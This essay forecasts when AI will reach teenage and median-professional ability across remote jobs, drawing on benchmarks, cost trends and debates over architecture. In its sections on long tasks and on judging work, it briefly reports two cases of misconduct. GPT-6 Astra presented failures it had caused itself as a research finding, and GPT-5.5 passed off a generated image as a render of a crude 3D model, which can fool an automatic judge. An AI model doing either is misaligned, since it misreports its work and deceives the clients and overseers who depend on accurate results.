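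*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) found this pattern when it tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but only 3 in vision.

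Khoja and Hiscott had pointed to the same bottleneck a year earlier. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test from human IQ batteries, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. This suggests the models could reason about the patterns but had trouble extracting them from images.

This gap has narrowed unevenly. On a set of spatial tasks where people average 89%, the 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 44%, and GPT-5 scored 71% in 2025. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered the vision questions with 90% consistency, but Claude Fable 5.2, a model of about the same general ability, answered them with 62%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models were consistently weak at tasks people find easy, using 2,876 short visual questions that ranged from reading text to tracking moving objects. Judging whether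 a filmed event is physically possible, which a 15-year-old does without trying, was even harder for models in 2025, when the best did only slightly better than chance. Remote work rarely requires this skill, so it probably matters less there than reading a crowded spreadsheet correctly.

### Getting it right every time

An assistant who files 98 invoices correctly and loses two may be more trouble than help if nobody knows which two. Language models are prone to similarly unpredictable errors because they usually pick each word partly at random from the probabilities they calculate, so they can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A small change in the question's wording can also change whether the answer is right.

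Kelly and colleagues measured both kinds of variation. They grouped their questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer every variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Such mistakes are easier for an employer to handle, because a firm can find out which tasks a system always fails and give them to someone else, whereas unpredictable errors require checking everything. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from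 questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people each answered the original question in every family, with pen and paper, and were right 91% of the time. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%, but a median 15-year-old would probably not get 16 in a row very often. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which tends to raise the human score, and that some earlier model had got wrong at least once, which tends to lower models' scores.

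On short questions, then, the best models may already be as reliable as a teenager, but they make different kinds of mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak. A supervisor who relies on experience of human error will check the wrong things. Errors also add up over a long job. A system that made 40 independent judgements a day, each with a 98% chance of being right, would have an error-free day less than half the time. A person would make more errors than that but would notice and correct many of them later, and *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't test whether models do.

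### Learning from a few examples

Sutskever told Patel that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He considers it obvious that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The standard training methods help explain this. Each example changes the model's internal numbers only slightly, so learning a skill usually takes many examples. In reinforcement learning, a long attempt at a task may teach the model only a little. By age 15, a person has heard or read very roughly 100 million words. Developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many.

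The comparison may be unfair, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare the teenager's eyes and muscles. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and recalls that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped our ability to do them, so if people learn those quickly too, they may have a better method of learning than AI does.

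Even if he is right, a forecaster can care less about how much data went into a model's original training than about how many examples the finished model needs for a new task. The original training happens once, much as evolution and childhood have already happened by the time someone starts a job. Results on new tasks have improved quickly. ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3, gives the solver a few examples of a hidden rule to apply to a new case. The winning entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to get there. In 2026 the winner reached 91%, as Faisal reports, and a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 36% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed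 about half as many actions per level as the median person.

This is strong evidence for quick learning where the task is short and an answer is plainly right or wrong, but most jobs are not like that. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if their training covers it well and the field offers an exact check of correctness, limits that human reasoning doesn't have. The paper predates the high scores on its own benchmark, so models may now need less training coverage, but the need for an exact check is harder to dismiss. Patel's example was a researcher who mentors students by showing them code and talking through problems. The students pick up a way of thinking, and nobody has to design a reward for each lesson. It would be stronger evidence here if a model learned a firm's taste in prose, or a manager's sense of which customers to worry about, from a few such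 conversations than if it got another perfect score on a puzzle game.

### Remembering for weeks

Lasting memory has probably been the hardest gap to close. The developer normally freezes the model's internal numbers after training. Anything that happens in use goes into the model's context, the text it can process at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless the surrounding software saves it. Khoja and Hiscott call long contexts a contortion that gives a false impression of long-term memory and isn't practical over weeks or months.

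The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A company with millions of customers would also have to keep a separate version of the model for each one or risk mixing their private information. A bad lesson could be hard to find and remove once it had spread through the model's billions of numbers.

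Developers have made more progress with written records. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system in which agents save the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and the small programs they have written in files that remain when the context fills up. The system scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with no training on the test games, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's prize for papers, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

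These methods have extended useful memory from a single conversation to several hours of work. One disagreement about this bar is whether they can extend it to several months. A month of practice at a firm changes how a bookkeeper reads the next invoice, partly in ways she couldn't write down, and she doesn't need to consult notes before each entry. A model that relies on notes has only what it recorded, and it has to find the right note when it needs it. On the other hand, firms already run largely on written records, and a model can search a year of them in seconds. For many jobs, looking things up quickly might be nearly as good as remembering them.

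A fairly simple trial could help settle this. An employer would give an AI system and several school-leavers the same unfamiliar job for eight weeks, correct each mistake once, and count how many corrected mistakes each repeated in the last week. The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a smaller test of this kind, which checks whether a system keeps applying corrections and preferences over time without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero on the broader ability that this test helps measure. A good result in the eight-week trial would be better evidence that a system had reached the 15-year-old level than any of the 2026 scores above.

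### From five gaps to one date

Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 on the ten-ability battery by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even a model that was perfect at everything else would need at least half of the points for storing long-term memories to reach 95. His median is therefore partly a forecast about continual learning, and it is earlier than any year in Sutskever's range. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning is about as far off as reasoning models were shortly before their release. Sutskever thinks present methods will peter out and researchers don't yet know how to build what is missing, so he disagrees with them about architecture as much as about dates.

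A forecast for this bar has to account for the need to close *all* the gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives these chances of each gap closing by the end of 2028: 95% for unfamiliar environments, 90% for vision, 90% for consistency, 80% for learning from a few examples and 50% for remembering over weeks. If the gaps close independently, the chance that all five have closed is only 31%, so the median for the whole bar is later than 2028 even though no single gap has a later median. If one advance tends to close several gaps at once, as better memory did on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed the 50% for the hardest gap. If the gaps are independent, becoming certain about vision would raise the 31% only to 34%, while raising the chance for memory to 70% would raise it to 43%. News about lasting memory should therefore change this forecast much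 more than another record on a visual benchmark.

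## Setting the bar at the median paid professional

At the professional level, an AI system matches the median person who does a job for pay, in nearly every remote occupation. Limiting the comparison to paid workers matters as much as choosing the median. Most adults in Britain can't translate a Portuguese contract, so an AI could do better than a typical adult and still be useless to a law firm. The median working translator produces drafts that clients accept, with an occasional clumsy or mistaken clause. A translator in the top tenth needs much less editing, and other translators consult the best in the world about disputed terms. AI could meet each of these four standards in a different year.

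The median is a lower bar than the phrase "professional quality" suggests, because half of the people in any job are below it and most of them keep the job. But it is a higher bar than passing a qualifying exam, because the median employee has usually been in the job for some years and knows the employer's customers, files and habits in addition to the trade.

Popular verdicts on AI often mix these standards. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's November model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. This definition sets a higher bar for skill than the median worker, but covering "most tasks" is a much lower bar than covering 99% of occupations. It also leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

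### Doing the tasks and holding the job

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on individual tasks from professional work. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker uses a price spreadsheet to prepare a quotation for a client. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Expert judges compare the AI's work with a human professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

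AI had reached parity on the tasks but had not taken over the 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) noted that the economic effects were still muted. Slow adoption probably explains part of this, and the design of the test explains another part. Every GDPval task comes with a clear request and the necessary information or a way to find it, so somebody has already decided what needs doing and for whom. The AI answers once, without having to ask the client what she meant or put a quotation aside when a more urgent order comes in. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored very high, professionals would delegate and check work, much as programmers now do, rather than be replaced.

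For the same article, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested AI agents on three tasks from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and judged whether he would use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's 50% date for success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website of a complex economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
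| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After about forty comments, Ho would still rather have rewritten it from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The best agent copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last of these dates is early 2029, yet Ho expects to keep his job for a handful of years after AI can do large chunks of it. His example is Epoch's podcast. If AI learned to prepare better questions than the staff, the hard part would become asking a good follow-up while the guest is talking. He thinks new bottlenecks can keep appearing for surprisingly long, because people often don't know what the next one is until they reach it. A forecaster who lists the tasks in a job and dates each one will therefore tend to predict too early a year for AI to do the whole job.

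In the freelance market, buyers can hand over a single task rather than a whole job. Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Small, self-contained orders seem to be declining first, though a weak market may explain some of the fall. Other freelance work is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found clients asking for new combinations of skills and giving AI-related projects larger budgets.

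### Whole projects from freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* tests larger pieces of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

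The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 earned that score on only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which would match 38 successes in 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current model would presumably do better.

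Better test conditions account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a separate critic agent that sent bad work back for revision. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, which had all of this too, with a smaller budget, so better models probably account for much of the progress.

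The 15.8% score doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do. The projects lean towards 3D models, video, audio and design, where weak vision hurts AI most, and include less of the writing and programming at which models are strong, so the score is probably too low as an estimate for all remote work. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required dealing with other people, which pushes the estimate up. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

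### Knowledge that stays inside the firm

A new employee learns which customers pay late, why one report follows a different calendar, and whom to ask for help. Developers can't train a model on most of this knowledge because it is in private files or people's heads.

Two programming benchmarks test how well models handle a project's own conventions. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks based on private code that Specific Labs licensed from real businesses. The tasks involve billing, taxes, moving customers to a new system and similar work. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with a success rate of 38.8%. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's change. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in a comparison that Anthropic published in November.

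These scores look low given that Latent Space's early testers, who tried GPT-6 Astra on their own practical tasks, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Both could be right, because code can run correctly and still break a convention that every programmer at the company knows, and people who test a model on their own projects can supply the missing context without noticing. Maintainers also reject changes from human programmers, so the 49% figure may understate how close AI is to the median professional.

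Firms can narrow the gap without any scientific advance by letting the AI search their messages, records and recorded meetings. Knowledge that nobody has written down or said aloud is harder to supply. The AI would have to pick it up from corrections, which again requires continual learning.

### Long assignments with unclear goals

After Ho's trial, Epoch ran a larger one in which six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of its work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire. It had one attempt and no help.

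In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier standards, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic even after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's own designer drew a simple chart.

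A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. But Epoch had already removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

Epoch's standard is probably higher than the median professional's, because a small research group can hire selectively. A human recruit could also ask questions and revise a first draft. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI can't yet replace Epoch's staff than it is of how far AI is from the median professional.

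ORGWorld simulates a whole working day, with changing responsibilities and company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of its nine-hour days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. An employee who failed three days in ten wouldn't keep the job, but the wide spread between current models suggests that this ability is improving fast.

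### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. If the job grows to 1,000 steps, the 99.9% system succeeds only 37% of the time, so matching the same success rate on a job ten times as long requires about a tenth of the error rate per step.

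People get through long jobs partly because they catch their own mistakes. If the 99% system noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, it too would finish 90% of the time. Good checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. Models are still poor at checking their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own output, so it added the critic. In one of Epoch's experiments, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

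On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer, though this arithmetic suggests they should fall. Models can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. In this kind of work, AI seems to fail more often because it lacks a skill than because small errors accumulate. Higher accuracy per step should help most in jobs for which AI already has the skills, such as software maintenance.

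### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a program can't easily tell whether an advertisement is good or whether a legal memo leaves out the case that matters most. Detailed checklists only partly help. Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet the items on a list and still fall short of professional standards.

Another option is to use an AI as the judge. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers tuned it until its average pass rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, it passed more than twice the share of projects that people did, with 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

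One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge that looked only at the picture would reward this work, and training with such a judge would presumably produce more of it.

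The automatic judge put the models in nearly the right order, which is encouraging because reinforcement learning mainly depends on identifying which of several attempts is better. But ranking models by their results on hundreds of projects is easier than ranking two attempts at the same project. Where no automatic judge is good enough, developers have to pay experts to score the attempts, so AI will probably reach the bar later in professions such as design and teaching than in programming.

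### What the work costs

Whether price delays the date depends on the cost limit in the forecaster's definition. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of nine tests, or about $35 an hour. Paying $26.54 is a bargain if the task would have taken a lawyer all day, but not if a clerk could have done it in half an hour. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

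Failed attempts raise the cost of each acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human professionals. The true figure is lower because many projects finished under the limit, but it excludes the cost of having someone review every attempt to find the good ones.

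Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $26.54 task would cost about $2 after one year and 16 cents after two. A system that costs 100 times the worker's wage to do a job would match the wage after 1.8 years, and one that costs 10,000 times the wage, the limit Muehlhauser set, would match it after 3.6 years.

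The cost of using AI for real jobs may not fall as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Developers can train a small, cheap model to do well on a familiar kind of test without giving it a large model's judgement in messy situations. If the cost of real work fell only fourfold a year (an invented rate), the 100-fold gap would take 3.3 years to close. Requiring AI to be as cheap as a person could therefore add a few years to a forecast.

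### Four jobs at both levels

The entries below are judgements, not measurements, about two hypothetical AI systems starting the same four remote jobs. One system is at the 15-year-old level and the other is at the professional level, and each gets the help that a new employee would get.

| Job | 15-year-old level, first day | 15-year-old level, after six months | Professional level, first day | Professional level, after six months |
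|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Answers simple questions from a script | Handles most customers about as well as the median agent | Handles ordinary complaints and looks up the firm's policies | Knows which exceptions the manager will allow |
| Bookkeeping | Copies invoices into the right boxes | Makes routine entries, but can't close the year's accounts | Keeps ordinary books correctly and asks about oddities | Closes the month alone and spots an invoice that looks wrong |
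| Software maintenance | Follows written instructions to restart a program | Fixes small, well-described faults under supervision | Fixes most faults but misses some local conventions | Knows why the strange parts of the code are there |
| Legal research | Searches for a phrase | Finds and summarises cases, but misjudges which ones matter | Writes a usable memo on an unfamiliar question | Knows the firm's past arguments and what each partner wants |

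Muehlhauser's training allowance would let a system at the level of a 15-year-old qualify in some occupations but leave it far short in others. Six months of training would nearly close the gap with the median professional in customer support, but not in legal research, where the median researcher has years of education and practice.

Current models don't fit either level. On the first day they look more like the professional, because they have read more tax guidance and case law than any bookkeeper or lawyer. They can also operate much of the software. OpenAI lists updating customer records and filling in online forms among GPT-6 Astra's uses, and the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. But a model changes much less than a person does over six months in the job. The firm would mostly gain a longer file of notes. It might also switch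 to a newer model, which would be more capable but no more familiar with the firm.

A capable model can also be too slow for a job. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin its answers in those tests, which is far too long for a live chat with a customer. Buyers can make the model 2.5 times as fast by paying double (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), but that would still leave the customer waiting.

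### From quick learner to professional

Teenagers become competent bookkeepers within a few years, so the professional level might follow soon after AI learns like a 15-year-old. Software could also get there faster than a teenager. Suppose, for illustration, that a trade takes 8,000 hours of practice, or about four years of full-time work. A system that learned at human speed but never stopped would finish in 11 months, and one that worked five times as fast would finish in just over two. It would probably also start with the book knowledge that models already have.

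Some lessons can't be learned faster, though. A bookkeeper at one firm handles only one year-end a year, and a lawyer may wait years to learn whether an argument holds up in court. Mazeika and colleagues left search-engine optimisation out of their index because evaluators would have to wait for the results. Thousands of copies of an AI could each work through a year-end at a different firm, but the developer would have to combine their lessons without leaking clients' secrets, and the firms would have to trust learners with real accounts.

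The argument is also weaker for the hardest occupations, which many median 15-year-olds could never learn to do well. For most remote jobs, a gap of one to three years between the two levels seems reasonable, with some chance of a much longer one. Ord's guess of six months to 20 years is wider, but it is for senior jobs, which demand more than the median one.

### Professionals first, one occupation at a time

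AI could also reach the professional level before it can learn like a teenager, if developers can build separate training for each occupation.

The uneven abilities of current models are evidence for this possibility. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while leading models still miscounted objects in photographs, a combination not seen in any human mathematician. AI has advanced fastest in subjects with many tasks that a computer can check, which suggests that a model can become an expert in one field before it has all of a teenager's basic abilities. Models' strengths also vary by developer. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialised data companies to build 206 professional tasks in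 fields from chip design to law, and such companies could also supply training tasks.

If preparing a model for one occupation cost $20 million (an invented figure), 500 occupations would cost $10 billion, which the largest companies could afford. But even with enough money, a model trained as a bookkeeper would learn what bookkeepers have in common and still lack what a particular firm's bookkeeper knows. Weak vision or memory would also limit models in hundreds of occupations at once. Preparing a model for a rare occupation might never earn back its cost, so training for one occupation at a time would reach the typical occupation early and the 99% threshold late.

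AI will probably match the median professional in programming and many other occupations before it learns like a median 15-year-old. It will probably reach 99% of remote occupations only afterwards, once it learns well enough that most of them no longer need a separate training project. Results in neglected kinds of work would help test this. If models improved at arranging songs or transcribing music as quickly as at programming, without special training for either music task, their progress would be coming more from general ability than from separate preparation, and AI might reach the last occupations soon after the first.

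## Guessing what kind of system gets there first

Each new release of the chess engine Stockfish beats the last, but extending its ratings into the 2030s wouldn't predict when it could draft a contract, because getting better at chess doesn't lead to that ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a related point about going beyond human level. Extra computing power makes a chess engine stronger, but it does little against some other problems, which people solve with clever shortcuts. A trend in language models' scores therefore supports a date for human-level AI only if systems of that kind can reach human level. A forecaster who extends the trend is also guessing the architecture, meaning the design of the system and how it learns.

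Sarma and colleagues say the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether scaling up present methods will produce AGI. They divide this into whether the methods will keep improving with scale and whether that improvement will lead to general intelligence. People who think scale will be enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) needs a few targeted innovations tend to say the 2030s or 2040s, and those who expect a more radical departure from present methods may say the 2050s or later.

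Views on what kind of system will get there first can move one person's median by decades. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers concerned with AI risk. In it, Demski admits that when he has recently talked with Benson-Tilsen he expects superintelligence to take decades, but when he has recently talked with Kokotajlo he expects it in less than ten years.

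### Five candidates

Developers could reach human-level AI by improving today's systems with a bigger model, more practice tasks or better agent software, while keeping the current design, in which nearly all the learning happens before release. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents as a path to AGI, argues for better agent software. It accepts that larger models work better but says that each increase in a single model's size brings a smaller gain than the last.

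A more ambitious plan keeps the transformer and adds a lasting memory. The simplest kind is a file of notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this quite useful over 2026 and 2027, though models also have to learn when to ignore a note. In its example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Another kind of memory would change the model's internal numbers as it works. For example, researchers have trained a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of adjustments that teach the model what the document says.

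Some researchers would rather build a system that learns mainly from its own experience, with little or no human writing to imitate. One method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 70% after it moves and its opponent replies. The change suggests the first estimate was too low, so the program raises it slightly without waiting for the game to end. After millions of such corrections, it can evaluate positions that no human has analyzed for it.

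AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, beat Stockfish without studying any human games. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and studied under Sutton, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a start-up to apply the approach far more widely, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* from the news site Transformer. The brain's dopamine system seems to use the same algorithm. Steven Byrnes, who looks to the brain for clues about AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain proves a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" can exist, and that researchers have yet to discover it.

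Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and launched AMI Labs, is betting on world models, which learn to predict what will happen around them and what their own actions will change. A video generator has to predict every pixel, but LeCun's design compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts only the next summary, so it could ignore fluttering leaves while tracking an approaching car. A second component would act, learn from the consequences and use the predictions to plan. A robot running one version has moved objects it had never seen. In an office, the same method might plan a product launch by predicting the effect of each step.

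General-purpose world models are still at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, whose start-up Odyssey builds them, compares today's models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The best training data would be first-person videos of everyday tasks, which are much harder to collect than text. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

The last candidate is a successor designed largely by AI. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that a language model needn't be capable of continual learning if it is a good enough researcher to invent a method for it. He doubts this will happen soon because he expects language models to have difficulty producing ideas outside their own paradigm. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 12 researchers recorded their expectations before testing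 agents on such work. Seven gave the agents a 30% chance or less of reaching the highest bar of success, and one gave them 95%. Seven expected any shortfall to come from a lack of creativity and judgment, and only one expected it to come from poor execution.

### Copying ideas and originating them

Benson-Tilsen assumes that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. In his view, evolution found them through an enormous search with constant feedback on which designs worked, while human researchers have found few of them. Someone who expects AGI soon must therefore think that today's models are evidence that these few are nearly enough. He doesn't think they are, because the models do badly at truly novel tasks, need far more examples than people do, and accomplish much less than a person with the same knowledge would.

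His main distinction is between copying an idea and originating it, which doesn't require being the first to have it. A child who works out for herself what makes something a chair, and only later learns the word, has originated the concept, although billions of people had it before her. In his view, language models don't learn this way. He suspects that people who expect this to change soon think that because AI can do more tasks every year, it will soon do the creative ones too. That reasoning assumes that creative tasks are the same kind of task as those AI can already do.

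Demski agreed about the weakness. A language model could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook could, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly new way. Its proofs of new theorems usually contained a logical error, and with newer models the error was just harder to spot.

He replied that each new training method raises the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can't do much better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training with automatic checking raises it again, because the model can practise on problems until it finds solutions that nobody showed it. Demski imagined models eventually reaching the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that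 follows from what people already know.

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that models have largely overcome the weakness Demski described. A computer checked every step, so the proof has no hidden error. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a steady stream of other conjectures solved that month, some by a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system on a laptop.

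A narrower form of Benson-Tilsen's argument still holds. A proof is a deduction from accepted axioms, so even a spectacular one lies within their deductive closure. People also contributed. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In a post about the proof, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who recalls guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

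It is hard to tell from the outside whether a system has produced an original idea. The start-up Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet built like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it designed something similar. Scientists had already been publishing papers on such structures for decades. Better evidence of originality would be a concept that a model introduced without prompting and that mathematicians then found indispensable.

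Most remote work requires little originality of this kind. Accountants and paralegals apply concepts that other people worked out, and if recombining known ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is probably enough for their work too. The example of the child and the chair is a bigger problem. A new employee forms her own idea of a difficult customer from the first few she meets, and may never put it into words. If models can't do the same, Benson-Tilsen's argument implies a much longer delay for the 15-year-old level than for the professional level.

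### Learning from too few examples

Another argument is that models won't learn many jobs because they need huge numbers of examples and those jobs supply only a few. Demski disputes that models need so many. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. They have matched GPT-2 by adjusting the transformer and going through the data more times. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. Today's models may therefore need so many examples partly because developers have had plenty of text and little reason to make models learn from less.

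However, Demski himself estimates that GPT-2 wrote at roughly a middle-school level, so most of the gap remains despite the BabyLM result. The 2026 scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles are better evidence against the premise, at least for tasks with a definite answer.

Some of the rival designs also learn slowly. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving cars, which do learn from experience, have driven more than 200 million miles, or nearly seven million hours at 30 miles an hour, plus billions of simulated miles. Anyone who rejects language models because they learn slowly should expect a design based on experience to need a discovery too.

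### Adding the missing parts

Many people accept some of these complaints and still expect the transformer to reach human level with additions. OpenAI has already made two large ones, training for conversation in 2022 and training for step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Demski takes this as a sign that the leading companies will change methods when one stops producing improvements. The remaining gaps are fairly well known, and each has at least one plausible remedy.

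An audience member at an earlier live debate between the two compared this to whack-a-mole, since someone who keeps fixing problems one at a time should expect more that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like and try again. They may also need to solve only enough of the problems for AI to take over solving the rest.

Byrnes doubts that notes can make up for the lack of a lasting memory. He imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it the textbooks to read. The text passes through a fixed number of layers for each token the model produces, and Byrnes thinks this leaves too few steps to work out from nothing what a matrix is, then how to multiply matrices, then what an eigenvector is. A student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she finds the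 early chapters easy. The model can take notes, but its network doesn't change, so it understands the notes no better than it understood the textbook.

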